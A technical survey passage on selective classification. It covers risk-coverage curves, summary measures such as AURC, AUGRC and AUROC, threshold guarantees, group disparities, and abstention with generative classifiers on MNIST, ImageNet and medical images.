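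Their test set has 17,556 spectra from only 2,998 molecules, and a model that fails on one spectrum of a molecule will often fail on the others. Clustered errors carry less information than the same number of independent errors, so a binomial bound that counts every spectrum separately can be too low. The same applies to several digits by one writer or several scans of one patient. It is safer to split such data by writer or patient, and to measure sample size by the number of writers or patients instead of images.

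### Alternatives to the search

*Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) describes another way to avoid the correction, which is to choose the threshold on one set of labelled examples and compute the bound on a second. Only one threshold is tested on the second set, so the bound can use all of $\delta$. But each set is smaller. Splitting 1,000 validation images in half leaves about 250 accepted images for the bound at 50% coverage. With no errors among them the bound is 1.2%, and with one error it is 1.9%, compared with 1.48% for SGR with one error in 500. For small samples, neither approach is clearly better.

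Learn then Test, a later method, works through a list of thresholds in an order fixed in advance, usually from strict to lenient, and stops at the first one whose bound exceeds the maximum risk. It can use all of $\delta$ at every step because it can accept a threshold that is too lenient only if the earliest such threshold on the list passes, which happens with probability at most $\delta$. The list should not start with a threshold that accepts only a few images, because that threshold will fail for lack of data and end the search.

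These precautions make a large difference. Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, compared ways of setting thresholds for language models that choose from options supplied with each question. They ran 190 evaluations, drawing the validation sample thousands of times in each. Thresholds based on the observed accuracy alone failed to deliver the promised accuracy in 147 evaluations, while Learn then Test delivered it in all 190. A less strict Bayesian bound accepted more items on average in 128 evaluations and fewer in none, but it lacks the guarantee. On newly collected items, where the data may have shifted, even the methods with bounds failed to deliver the promised accuracy in two of six cases.

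### Guarantees on average

SGR and Learn then Test guarantee that the chosen threshold is safe for all but a small share of possible validation sets. Conformal risk control guarantees only that the expected loss, averaged over both validation sets and new images, stays below a limit. Some validation sets may therefore give a threshold that is too lenient, provided that lower losses with other sets keep the average below the limit.

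The original conformal risk control method needs a loss that never rises as the threshold rises. Selective risk can rise, because a higher threshold can remove right answers faster than wrong ones. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) replaces this condition with stability, which means that the choice of threshold must not depend too much on any single validation image. Its method takes the lowest threshold that meets the limit on the validation set, then estimates from resampled data how much the loss changes when one image is left out. Tightening the limit by that amount gives a more cautious version.

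Angelopoulos tested both versions on ImageNet with a ResNet-152, 1,000 validation images and a required accuracy of 90%. Over 100 resamplings, the plain version's accuracy was slightly below 90% and the cautious version's was slightly above it. Learn then Test, with a 10% chance of failure, was far more conservative and its results varied more.

The estimated correction was 0.006, or 0.6 percentage points. This is small compared with a permitted error rate of 10%, but it is three times the 0.2% observed on the digits. The correction would exceed a limit of 0.2%, so the method suits moderate accuracy targets better than very strict ones. A hospital or post office will also choose its threshold from a single validation sample, so a guarantee that holds on average is less reassuring than one that holds for most samples.

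### One threshold or one per class

All these methods control the error rate over accepted images as a whole. A single threshold can still affect classes very differently, because some kinds of image are easier to model. The digit 1 is probably one of these, since it has few strokes and varies little. In the 2023 count model, about 16 styles covered most images of a 1, while most other digits had about 50 common styles. If these styles were equally common within a digit, the complexity term alone would lower the bound by 2.8 nats for a 1 and 3.9 nats for most other digits.

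A modest difference in average ELBO between digits can have a large effect on coverage. Suppose that ELBOs are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 nats and means of −11 for ones and −15 for eights. A threshold of −13.85, the median in the digit experiment, would then accept 92% of ones and 28% of eights. The means and standard deviation here are invented because *From pixels to planning* does not report coverage by digit, but anyone with the model's output could calculate the actual coverage in minutes.

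One remedy is to set a separate threshold for each predicted class. Setting each threshold at the class's median makes coverage equal across classes, though overall accuracy may fall because the classifier now declines some easy images of the digit 1 and answers on harder images of the digit 8. Setting the thresholds so that every class has the same maximum risk may leave coverage as uneven as before.

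How errors are grouped also matters. If the classifier labels an eight as a three, accuracy falls both among the images it labels three and among the true eights. Schmaltz (2025), in *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations*, aims for a minimum accuracy, such as 95%, under both groupings. The method considers only inputs that resemble correctly classified training examples, and requires a closer resemblance until every class has a threshold of at least 95%. If no restriction achieves this, it rejects every input.

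Setting a separate threshold for each class requires many more labelled images. With 1,000 validation digits and 50% coverage, each class has about 50 accepted images, and even if a class has no errors, the 95% upper confidence bound on its risk is 5.8%. Showing that one class has a risk below 1% at the same confidence level requires 299 accepted images with no errors. Showing this for all ten classes at once requires 528 per class, also with no errors.

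### Groups within a class

Uneven treatment can also affect groups that the classifier has no label for. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) examines five datasets in which a misleading cue usually accompanies the right answer. In one set of chest X-rays, patients with fluid around the lung often have a chest tube, so a model trained to detect the fluid can learn to look for the tube and miss fluid in patients without one. Jones and colleagues divided each dataset into groups by true label and cue, trained standard networks, and tracked each group's accuracy as the networks abstained more.

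Average accuracy rose on all five datasets, but the worst group's accuracy rose less than the others' or fell. On MultiNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, lowering coverage from 100% to 50% raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75%. The next-worst group's accuracy rose from 77% to 95%, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20. On CelebA, where the network identifies hair colour in photographs of faces, the worst group's accuracy fell as the network abstained more. On this group, the network was often most confident when it was wrong.

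Jones and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on how confidence is distributed, abstaining raises a group's accuracy if it is above 50% with no abstention and lowers it if it is below 50%. They also compared each classifier with a reference that gives the same numbers of right and wrong answers but spreads them over the groups at random. The real classifiers did substantially worse than this reference on the worst group.

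Their remedy is to train the network to minimise the loss on its worst group instead of the average loss. Abstaining then improved accuracy in every group, although small gaps remained on the chest X-rays and on a set of bird photographs. This training requires a group label for every training image, which hospitals and companies may not have or may not be allowed to collect. Separate thresholds for each group would also require a group label for each new image.

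Jones and colleagues tested scores based on the softmax response and on how predictions vary when dropout randomly switches off parts of a network. Nobody appears to have repeated the study with an ELBO, which can be lower for rare styles even when they are legible. If one group's style makes up 50% of a class and another's 1%, the difference in log priors alone is 3.9 nats, so a threshold on evidence could reject most of the smaller group. Selective risk would not reveal this, so the test results should include both coverage and errors for every identifiable group.

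## Measuring the trade between coverage and accuracy

Each threshold gives a classifier one coverage and one selective risk. A single pair is not enough to choose between scores, such as the ELBO and the class posterior, because one score may have lower risk at half coverage and the other when the classifier rejects only a few images. The risk-coverage curve shows the selective risk at every coverage, and several measures summarize the curve as a single number.

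### Drawing and reading the curve

To draw the curve, sort the test images from the highest score to the lowest and go down the list. After $i$ of $n$ images, the coverage is $i/n$ and the selective risk is the number of errors so far divided by $i$. Plot the risk against the coverage. Suppose a classifier labels ten images and gets the seventh and tenth in the ranking wrong:

| Coverage | Errors so far | Selective risk | Selective risk, perfect ranking |
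|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 60% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 1 | 14.3% | 0 |
| 80% | 1 | 12.5% | 0 |
| 90% | 1 | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| 100% | 2 | 20.0% | 20.0% |

The right end of the curve is the ordinary error rate, which is the same for every score that ranks the same predictions. A score unrelated to errors gives, on average, a horizontal line at that height. With a useful score, the curve stays low until coverage is high, then rises. It can also fall along the way, as it does here between 70% and 90% coverage, where the classifier answers two more images correctly. The left end is usually jagged because it is computed from few images, and an error on the top-ranked image would start the curve at 100%.

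A perfect ranking puts every correct prediction above every error, and no score can do better without changing the predictions. If the classifier's accuracy is $a$, the selective risk under this ranking is zero up to a coverage of $a$, and $1 - a/c$ at any higher coverage $c$.

Tied scores need a rule because the order within a tie is arbitrary. Without one, if the posterior rounds to 1 for hundreds of images, the curve can change each time the file is sorted. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro, 2025) gives each position in a tied group the group's average error, which is equivalent to averaging over all possible orders.

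Two common measures each use a single point on the curve. Risk at fixed coverage is the risk when the classifier has to answer on a set share of images. In the example, it is 12.5% at 80% coverage. Coverage at target risk is the highest coverage that keeps the risk within a limit. In the example, it is 60% for a limit of 10% and 90% for a limit of 12%, although the risk exceeds 12% at 70% and 80% coverage.

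A user of the classifier needs such points, but they don't determine most of the curve. The digit experiment reported only two, at half and full coverage. If these came from 1,000 images, the average risk over all coverages could be anywhere from about 0.002 to 0.039, depending on where the errors fell within each half.

### Four summary numbers

That average is the area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC. If $R_i$ is the selective risk after the first $i$ images,

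$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} R_i.$$

For the ten images, the area under the curve is 0.058. A perfect ranking of the same predictions gives 0.031, and a random ranking averages 0.20, which is the error rate. Wei, Lee and colleagues (2025) recommend in *Conservative Decisions with Risk Scores* that the curve and its area be used routinely to compare classifiers, partly because the area is an average risk and so is easy to interpret.

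AURC depends on the classifier's accuracy as well as on the ranking. Excess AURC, which subtracts the AURC of a perfect ranking, is 0.027 in the example. It is meant to isolate the quality of the ranking, but it still depends partly on accuracy. On a large test set, a random ranking has an excess AURC of $-a \log a$, where $a$ is the accuracy. That is 0.049 for a classifier with 95% accuracy and 0.179 for one with 80%, even though the ranking is uninformative in both cases.

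*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) instead proposes the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve (AUGRC), which is the average generalized risk over coverages. Generalized risk is the number of accepted errors divided by the number of all inputs, accepted or not. In the example, generalized risk is 0.1 at coverages of 70%, 80% and 90%, and 0.2 at full coverage, so AUGRC is 0.050. The best possible value is 0.030.

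AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the score detects errors. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen error. The classifier labels eight of the ten images correctly and two incorrectly, which makes 16 pairs of a right answer and an error. The right answer has the higher score in 14 of these pairs, so the AUROC is 14/16, or 0.875.

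| Measure | Example ranking | Perfect ranking | Random ranking, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| AURC (lower is better) | 0.058 | 0.031 | 0.200 |
| Excess AURC (lower is better) | 0.027 | 0 | 0.169 |
| AUGRC (lower is better) | 0.050 | 0.030 | 0.110 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.875 | 1 | 0.5 |

For large test sets, Traub and colleagues derive a simple relation between two of these measures:

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1 - \text{AUROC})\, a(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2.$$

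With ten images the formula gives 0.040, and the missing 0.010 is a small-sample effect that shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. AUGRC is the chance that one randomly drawn image is misclassified and also scores higher than a second. (The paper describes it as the chance that, of two random images, either both are errors or one is an error that outranks a right answer. That probability is twice the AUGRC.)

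### Why AUROC is not enough

AUROC does not depend on how many errors there are, so it can favour a classifier that is worse at some coverages and better at none. Suppose two classifiers each rank ten predictions from most to least confident. P makes one error, at rank 8, and Q makes three, at ranks 8, 9 and 10. Q's ranking is perfect, so its AUROC is 1, while P's is 0.78. But P's selective risk is never higher than Q's. Both risks are zero up to 70% coverage and 12.5% at 80%. By full coverage, P's risk has fallen to 10% and Q's has risen to 30%.

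This problem disappears when the predictions are fixed and only the score changes, as when comparing the ELBO with the class posterior of the same model. Accuracy is then constant, so AUGRC and AUROC rank the scores the same way. AURC and excess AURC also agree with each other, because they differ by a constant. The best-ranked score can therefore differ only between these two pairs of measures.

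### The dispute over AURC

The pairs can disagree because they weight errors differently. An error at rank $t$ raises the selective risk at every coverage from $t/n$ upwards, and it raises it most where few images have been accepted. It therefore adds

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=t}^{n} \frac{1}{j} \quad \text{to AURC, and} \quad \frac{n-t+1}{n^2} \quad \text{to AUGRC.}$$

Among 1,000 images, an error at rank 1 adds 11 times as much to AURC as an error at rank 500, but only twice as much to AUGRC.

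Traub and colleagues consider AURC's weighting excessive. Selective risk, they argue, suits a user who already knows that the classifier has accepted an image. Someone evaluating the whole system, before any threshold exists, should care about undetected errors among all inputs. They also require that a measure improve whenever accuracy or AUROC improves and the other stays fixed, which AURC does not always do. Two classifiers tested on 20 images each show how far it can depart from this:

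| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks of the errors | 1, 18, 19, 20 | 11, 12, 13, 14, 15 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 75% |
| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| AURC | 0.195 | 0.125 |
| Excess AURC | 0.169 | 0.085 |
| AUGRC | 0.065 | 0.100 |

A is more accurate and has the higher AUROC, but B has the better AURC and excess AURC because A made one confident error. Traub's team found a real case of this on CIFAR-10, where one method had better accuracy and AUROC than another but a worse AURC. Four of its 446 errors caused the peaks in its risk-coverage curve up to about 27% coverage. The images behind such confident errors were mostly ambiguous or wrongly labelled, so AURC may partly measure mistakes in the test labels.

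Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six datasets and found that replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three on five of them. Zhou, Gruber and colleagues (2026) share the concern about weighting. In *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration*, they note that the order among highly confident predictions often means little, and they train with a variant of AURC that ignores it.

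Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro considered AUGRC for their study of Android malware detectors but kept excess AURC. They are concerned about malicious apps that a detector confidently passes as harmless, since no analyst will look at them, so they want a measure that gives extra weight to low coverage. The two measures ranked their detectors similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.91. They accept that excess AURC still depends on the error rate, so they report it alongside a measure of detection performance.

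The example of 20 images supports both sides. At 50% coverage, A has a selective risk of 10% and B has none. At 85% coverage, A's risk is 6% and B's is 29%. The curves cross at 55% coverage. A clinic that can review half of all images should prefer B, and one that can review only a few should prefer A. Neither area shows which is better for each clinic. If the likely range of coverage is known, averaging the risk over that range alone is more useful, and Traub and colleagues suggest a partial AUGRC for this. For a median split like the one on the digits, excess AURC is probably more relevant, provided someone checks the labels of the top-ranked errors.

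### Calibration is a separate property

A classifier is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right. For example, nine in ten predictions made with a confidence of 0.9 should be correct. The usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), groups predictions by confidence and averages the difference between confidence and accuracy over the groups.

A calibrated score may not be useful for abstaining. Herzog and colleagues give the extreme case of a classifier that reports its overall accuracy as its confidence in every prediction. If it is right 95% of the time and always reports 0.95, its ECE is zero, but errors and correct answers get the same score. A score can also rank every correct answer above every error even when its probabilities are badly wrong. The ELBO is not a probability of being right, so ECE does not apply to it, but every measure in the previous sections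 does.

Albzour and Lam (2026), in *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification*, report a case where the two properties moved in opposite directions. They trained two networks to tell normal from abnormal cervical cells on a set of 917 images, and compared the better network with an average of both:

| | Better network | Average of both |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 96.6% | 97.3% |
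| ECE | 0.025 | 0.034 |
| AURC | 0.0045 | 0.0022 |
| Coverage before the first error | 18.3% | 72.8% |
| Abnormal cells called normal | 10 | 14 |

Averaging halved AURC and made calibration worse. The coverage before the first error depends on the position of one image, so its gain is less impressive than it looks. The last row shows why all these measures need caution in their usual form, since they count a missed abnormality and a false alarm as equally bad. One can instead assign a penalty to each kind of error and still use the curve and its areas.

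In *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) conclude that calibration is neither necessary nor sufficient for abstaining well. They trained language models with a reward based on AURC and obtained a better trade-off between risk and coverage than with a reward for calibration.

Recalibrating a score after training seldom improves how it ranks predictions. Temperature scaling, the most common method, divides all of a network's class scores by one number before the softmax. With three or more classes, this can change the order of predictions by confidence, as Rabanser and Papernot show by an example. Albzour and Lam's statement that it does not is true only with two classes. In the example, one input has class scores of −2, −3 and −3, and another has 0, −0.1 and −3. Their top probabilities are 0.58 and 0.51. Dividing the class scores by 3 changes these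 probabilities to 0.41 and 0.43, which reverses the order. Such reversals are uncommon, and the gains from them are usually small.

### Estimating the area from a finite test set

An AURC from a test set estimates the value one would get from unlimited data. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, rewrite that value as an ordinary average error in which each image has a weight of

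$$-\log(1 - G),$$

where $G$ is the share of images with the same or a lower score. The weight is 0.69 for an image in the middle of the ranking and 4.6 for one that scores higher than 99% of the others. The weights average to one, so AURC redistributes the error rate towards confident errors.

On a finite test set of $n$ images, $G$ is unknown and only the rank is available. The usual AURC formula corresponds to giving the image ranked $r$th from the bottom a weight of $H_n - H_{n-r}$, where $H_n = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1n$. Among the ten images, the error seventh from the top is fourth from the bottom and has a weight of 0.479. The error at the bottom has a weight of 0.1, and the sum of the two weights divided by ten is again 0.058.

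Zhou and colleagues prove that these weights are biased, slightly too high for images near the bottom of the ranking and too low for those near the top. The bias vanishes as the test set grows, and the error in the estimated AURC shrinks at least as fast as $\sqrt{\log n / n}$. Going from 1,000 to 4,000 images lowers this bound by about 45%. In experiments, they divided test sets into batches of 8 to 1,024 images and compared each batch's estimate with the value for the whole set. The usual estimate converged to that value as the batches grew. SELE, an earlier approximation designed for training, was too low and did not always improve with more images.

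A single error can change the AURC substantially, even though the estimate converges in the long run. With 1,000 test images and an accuracy of 95.1%, a perfect ranking has an AURC of 0.0012. A single error at rank 1 adds 0.0075, about six times as much, and that error may be a labelling mistake. Traub and colleagues account for chance variation by drawing 500 random resamples of each test set, with replacement, and ranking the scores on each one. The same method gives an interval for any of the areas. When comparing two scores on the same images, it is best to compute the difference within each resample, because chance variation in the images affects both scores.

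Published AURC values may also follow different conventions, so they are hard to compare across papers unless the authors state how they computed them. Albzour and Lam divided their data into five parts and tested on each in turn. The AURC values in the table above are averages over the parts and show a reduction of 52%. When they pooled all predictions into one ranking, the values were 0.0072 and 0.0020, a reduction of 72%. Pooling mixes confidences from differently calibrated networks, so the pooled ranking is partly a comparison between networks. They also computed the area over coverages from $1/n$ to 1 instead of from zero, which makes it slightly larger.

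### Softmax response as a baseline

A new confidence score should at least beat the softmax response. Rabanser and Papernot report that a large 2023 comparison by Jaeger and colleagues found this simple score is often hard to beat. They also cite a 2023 study of 523 ImageNet classifiers by Galil and colleagues, in which temperature scaling improved selective prediction.

Traub and colleagues reran the Jaeger benchmark with AUGRC. The table shows four of the 13 scores, tested on images from the same source as the training images. AUGRC values are multiplied by 1,000. "Dropout average" averages the class probabilities over several runs with dropout. ConfidNet is an added network trained to predict confidence. In Deep Gamblers, the network learns during training when to abstain, and the version shown ranks its predictions by entropy.

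| Dataset | Softmax response | Dropout average | ConfidNet | Deep Gamblers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife camera photographs | 48.0 | 42.8 | 82.0 | 52.0 |
| ImageNet objects in 13 groups | 6.86 | 6.89 | 6.89 | 6.33 |
| Tissue slides | 8.13 | 5.64 | 4.36 | 3.46 |
| CIFAR-100 | 54.6 | 53.1 | 57.5 | 55.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.93 | 4.56 | 4.70 | 4.09 |
| House numbers | 3.44 | 3.40 | 3.43 | 3.41 |

None of the 13 scores consistently beat the softmax response across the whole benchmark, which also includes shifted images. The dropout average came closest, beating it on five of the six datasets here. Deep Gamblers more than halved AUGRC on the tissue slides, but on slides from a different source its AUGRC was 123, worse than the softmax response's 91.3. AUGRC also depends on accuracy, and some of these methods change the predictions, so part of any gain may come from accuracy rather than ranking.

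In Rabanser and Papernot's later experiments on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling greatly improved calibration but left excess AURC almost unchanged. An ensemble of five separately trained networks reduced excess AURC the most. Softmax response therefore remains a sensible baseline, and averaging over several networks or runs is the most dependable way to improve on it. None of the scores in either study is an ELBO.

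### The gap to a perfect ranking

Rabanser and Papernot ask why real classifiers fall short of a perfect ranking. At each coverage $c$ they define a gap $\Delta(c)$, the selective accuracy of a perfect ranking minus the selective accuracy of the real one. Among the ten images, the gap at 70% coverage is 14.3 percentage points and at 90% it is zero. Averaging the gap over all coverages gives excess AURC. They then bound it by five terms:

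$$\Delta(c) \le \varepsilon_{\text{Bayes}} + \varepsilon_{\text{approx}} + \varepsilon_{\text{rank}} + \varepsilon_{\text{stat}} + \varepsilon_{\text{misc}}.$$

The Bayes term is the error rate that even the best possible classifier would have on the accepted images, because some are ambiguous. The approximation term is the further loss from using a weaker classifier. The ranking term is the difference in expected accuracy between the accepted images and the same number of images on which the classifier is most likely to be right. The statistical term covers chance variation in a finite test set. The last term covers practical problems, mainly incomplete training and distribution shift.

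The published formula for the approximation term has an error. For two classes, 0 and 1, it compares the chance that the classifier is right with the probability of class 1, when it should use the probability of the more likely class. The bound as printed can therefore fail. For example, if every image has a 10% chance of belonging to class 1 and the classifier always predicts class 1, the gap at 5% coverage is 90 points, but the bound is only 10 points plus the allowance for chance.

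With this corrected, the bound holds but counts some losses twice. The classifier in the earlier example of two overlapping classes was the best possible one. At 50% coverage, thresholding the total evidence gave an error rate of 27.7%, compared with 4.0% for the top posterior. A perfect ranking would make no errors at that coverage, so the gap for total evidence is 27.7 points. The Bayes term is also 27.7 points, because the classifier accepts so many ambiguous inputs. The ranking term is 23.7 points, which brings the bound to 51.4. It is simpler to split the gap exactly. Ranking by the wrong score accounts for 23.7 points, and the other 4.0 would remain with the best score that can be computed from the image.

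Those 4.0 points also show why a perfect ranking is usually out of reach. It requires knowing which answers are wrong, and no score can determine that for an image that could equally be a four or a nine. The perfect ranking is still a useful reference because anyone can compute it from the accuracy alone.

The five terms work better as a list of causes to investigate than as a budget that adds up, and Rabanser and Papernot tested several of them:

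- Classifier strength: on CIFAR-100 and a set of car photographs, larger networks came closer to the perfect ranking than a small one.
- Ambiguity: they used versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 that several people had relabelled. The more the labellers disagreed about a group of images, the lower the selective accuracy on it.
- Ranking: besides the ensembles, a training method that gradually corrects doubtful labels narrowed the gap slightly.
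- Distribution shift: the gap widened as they corrupted images more heavily, and it was also wider on tissue slides from a new hospital. Abstaining no longer picked out the difficult images reliably.

Replacing the class posterior with the ELBO as the abstention score, while keeping the predictions, can change only the order in which images are rejected. No choice of score will close the gap between a digit classifier and the ideal trade between coverage and accuracy if most of that gap comes from ambiguous digits. A better model may help more than a better score if the main cause is a poor model of handwriting.

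### What to report

A reader should be able to judge an abstention result without rerunning the experiment. For an ELBO threshold, that takes the following:

1. Accuracy at full coverage. A selective accuracy of 99.8% is a large improvement for a classifier with 95% accuracy and a small one for a classifier with 99.5%.
2. The whole risk-coverage curve, with the intended operating range marked. If space allows only a few points, they should include high coverages such as 80%, 90% and 95%, where weak scores are easiest to detect. Any area should come with its formula and the rule for ties.
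3. Softmax response from an ordinary network trained on the same images. For a generative classifier, the top class posterior of the same model belongs on the plot too.
4. The curve for a perfect ranking of the same predictions, and the horizontal line for a random one.
5. Sample sizes and intervals: the number of test images, the number of accepted errors at each quoted point with a binomial interval, and a resampling interval for each area. The report should also state which images served for training, for setting the threshold and for testing.

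A small file with the score, prediction and true class of every test image would let readers compute any measure of coverage or accuracy that the paper leaves out.

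## Results with deep generative classifiers

Most studies of deep generative classifiers threshold something other than the ELBO, and few report a risk-coverage curve. The early studies, from 2017 to 2021, mainly examined foreign images and adversarial attacks, which alter an image to make a classifier err. Since 2025, researchers have also used diffusion models and related methods to abstain on difficult medical images.

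### Distance to the closest generated image

In *Safer Classification by Synthesis* (2017), Wang, Wang and colleagues trained one generator for each MNIST digit. They tried VAEs and also generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn to make images that a second network cannot tell from real ones. To classify an image, they looked for the closest match each generator could produce and chose the digit whose match had the smallest distance to the image. They used the same distance as the confidence score.

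This score is related to the evidence of the predicted class but is not an ELBO. With a Gaussian decoder of fixed variance, ranking images by distance ranks them by fit alone and leaves out complexity.

The VAE version classified 98.35% of the digits correctly and the GAN version 97.81%. To test abstention, Wang and colleagues added 31,460 characters from Omniglot, a collection of handwriting in 50 alphabets, after removing some that looked like digits. Real digits made up only 24% of the mixture, and any answer on an Omniglot character counted as an error. The baseline was an ordinary convolutional network that could also abstain, based on its softmax response.

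The ordinary network's selective risk never fell below 6.1%. It gave 5,644 images the same top confidence of 1, and 343 of them were Omniglot characters. The generative classifiers' risk fell to zero at low coverage. At high coverage the ordinary network did better because it was more accurate on real digits.

The softmax response failed less badly than this suggests. Only 1.1% of the Omniglot characters reached a confidence of 1, compared with about 53% of the digits. Ranking the tied images by the gap between the two largest class scores might also have separated some of them.

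Wang and colleagues got better results by using the generators' distance to decide whether to answer and the ordinary network to choose the digit. At every coverage level, this combination's risk was no higher than the ordinary network's. But because three quarters of the images were foreign, the experiment mostly tests how well the method detects foreign images, not how well it ranks mistakes on real digits.

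### Low evidence or uncertain output

Li, Bradshaw and Sharma tested whether it is better to reject images based on evidence or on uncertain output, using the VAE-based models they call "deep Bayes". Their evidence rule rejects images with low total evidence. A joint rule rejects an image if the joint probability of the image and its predicted class is below a threshold set for that class. A divergence rule uses only the class probabilities, and rejects an image if they differ too much from the average for training images of the predicted class. They set the thresholds to reject 5% of clean training images, then measured how many successful attacks each rule rejected.

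The best rule depended on the attack. On MNIST, the evidence and joint rules detected attacks that could change each pixel by up to a limit of 0.3 or more, on a scale from 0 to 1, which is easy to see. Carlini and Wagner's attack looks for a small change just large enough to alter the answer, so the top two classes end up with almost equal probabilities. The divergence rule rejected over 95% of these attacks on every classifier, including the discriminative ones. Many of the altered digits also looked ambiguous. These results fit the distinction between unlikely images, which can be detected from the evidence, and ambiguous ones, which require the posterior.

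Evidence worked less well on photographs. In a task with only airplanes and frogs, the evidence and joint rules missed attacks that changed pixels by up to 0.1, although the distortion was visible. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma then used all ten CIFAR-10 classes and gave their models features from an ordinary network instead of pixels. The joint rule worked much better on these features.

These detection rates cover only attacks that fooled the classifier, so they are not selective risks. For the airplanes and frogs, the researchers attacked only images that every model had classified correctly, which excludes the natural mistakes that a reject option is usually meant to catch.

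### One autoencoder per digit

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, also trained a separate VAE for each digit. To classify an image, they tried 8,000 random values of $z$ for each digit and improved the best one with 50 steps of optimisation. They did not use the encoder for this because an attacker could fool it. The model reached 99.0% accuracy on clean images, compared with 99.1% for an ordinary network.

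Their confidence score combines evidence and posterior in one formula:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\alpha \ell_y(x)} + \eta}{\sum_c \big(e^{\alpha \ell_c(x)} + \eta\big)}.$$

Here $\ell_y(x)$ is the estimated ELBO for digit $y$, $\alpha$ is a scale fitted to labelled data, and $\eta$ is a small positive offset. Setting $\eta = 0$ would give Bayes' rule with equal priors and rescaled ELBOs. The positive offset makes all ten probabilities approach 0.1 when the ELBO is very low for every digit.

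Schott and colleagues chose $\eta$ so that the median confidence on clean test digits was 0.9. If the terms for the other nine digits are negligible, $e^{\alpha \ell_y}$ is $80\eta$ for the median image. For an image whose scaled ELBO is 4.4 nats lower, $e^{\alpha \ell_y}$ is only $\eta$, and the confidence falls to 2/11, or 0.18. If two digits both have the median value of $80\eta$ for the same image, the confidence is 81/170, or 0.48. A single threshold on this score can therefore reject both unlikely and ambiguous images.

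To test the score on foreign images, the researchers altered random noise to make a model give a chosen digit a probability of at least 0.9. Ordinary networks gave this much confidence to unrecognisable images, but the VAE-based model did not. Adding the offset to an ordinary network did not help, which suggests the benefit came from the ELBOs and not from the formula alone.

Schott and colleagues came close to running an abstention experiment but did not run one. Since the median confidence was 0.9, a threshold of 0.9 would have given 50% coverage, as the median split did in *From pixels to planning*. The accuracy above that threshold would have shown how much abstaining helps a digit model that is already 99.0% accurate. The method did not extend easily to photographs, and a preliminary version reached only 54% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

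### A normalizing flow on ImageNet

*Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification* (Mackowiak, Ardizzone and colleagues, 2021) presents a generative classifier for the thousand classes of ImageNet. The classifier uses a normalizing flow, an invertible network that turns an image into a list of as many numbers as the image has pixel values. Each class forms a Gaussian cluster in the space of these lists. Because the network is invertible, it gives the exact density of an image under each class, so the classifier doesn't need a lower bound on the log evidence.

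A training weight, $\beta$, balances modelling images against separating classes. In the table, bits per colour value measure how well the model describes images (lower is better). The last column is the AUROC for telling corrupted images from clean ones, averaged over 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and snow.

| Model | Accuracy | Bits per colour value | Detection of corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
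| Flow, $\beta = 0$ (density only) | – | 2.59 | 77.5% |
| Flow, $\beta = 1$ | 67.3% | 4.34 | 75.6% |
| Flow, $\beta = 2$ | 71.7% | 6.14 | 73.6% |
| Flow, $\beta = 8$ | 74.6% | 12.35 | 65.9% |
| Flow, $\beta = 32$ | 76.2% | 22.68 | 55.8% |
| Flow, $\beta = \infty$ (classes only) | 76.3% | 47.01 | 44.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 77.4% | – | – |

(For $\beta = 1$, Mackowiak and colleagues give an average detection score of 67.9%, but their 15 separate values average 75.6%.)

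As classification accuracy rose, the density estimates got worse. Even at $\beta = 1$, the model uses 1.75 more bits per colour value than the pure density model. An image has 150,528 colour values, so its log density is about 183,000 nats lower on average. The most accurate flow classified images almost as well as the ResNet-50, but its evidence was worse than chance at detecting corruption.

The detection score rejects images whose total evidence is unusually high or low. With $\beta = 2$, it detected three kinds of noise with an AUROC of about 95% or more, but its AUROC on snow was only 31%. A classifier may still recognise a noisy or snowy image, so detecting corruption is not the same as detecting mistakes.

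The paper's calibration results come closer to measuring selective risk, although they use the posterior instead of the evidence. Among predictions with a posterior of at least 0.997, the flow with $\beta = 1$ had an error rate of about 1.2%, compared with 2.0% for the ResNet-50. The ResNet-50 could still have the lower error rate at equal coverage, since the flow is less accurate overall and may have reached 0.997 on far fewer images.

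### What followed

Later work used diffusion models, often to improve accuracy under distribution shift. Li, Kumar and Pathak, whose diffusion classifier did well on slides from a new hospital, also tested it on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the background is a misleading cue. On the group with the lowest accuracy, their classifier was right 79.4% of the time, compared with 32.2% for a network with standard training.

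If Jones and colleagues' 50% accuracy threshold holds here, abstaining should hurt this group with the standard network and help it with the diffusion classifier. This is only a prediction, because the published accuracies were measured without abstention.

### Medical images

In *Conditional Diffusion Models Are Medical Image Classifiers*, Favero, Saremi and colleagues (2025) measured accuracy with abstention. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion to tell melanoma from benign skin lesions and to recognise fluid around the lung in chest X-rays. Each task had two equally common classes. Without fine-tuning, the model did no better than guessing.

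For each image, they drew 501 combinations of noise and noise level. For every draw, the class with the smaller denoising error received one vote, and the class with more votes became the prediction. The uncertainty score was the entropy of the vote shares, which is highest when the votes are evenly split.

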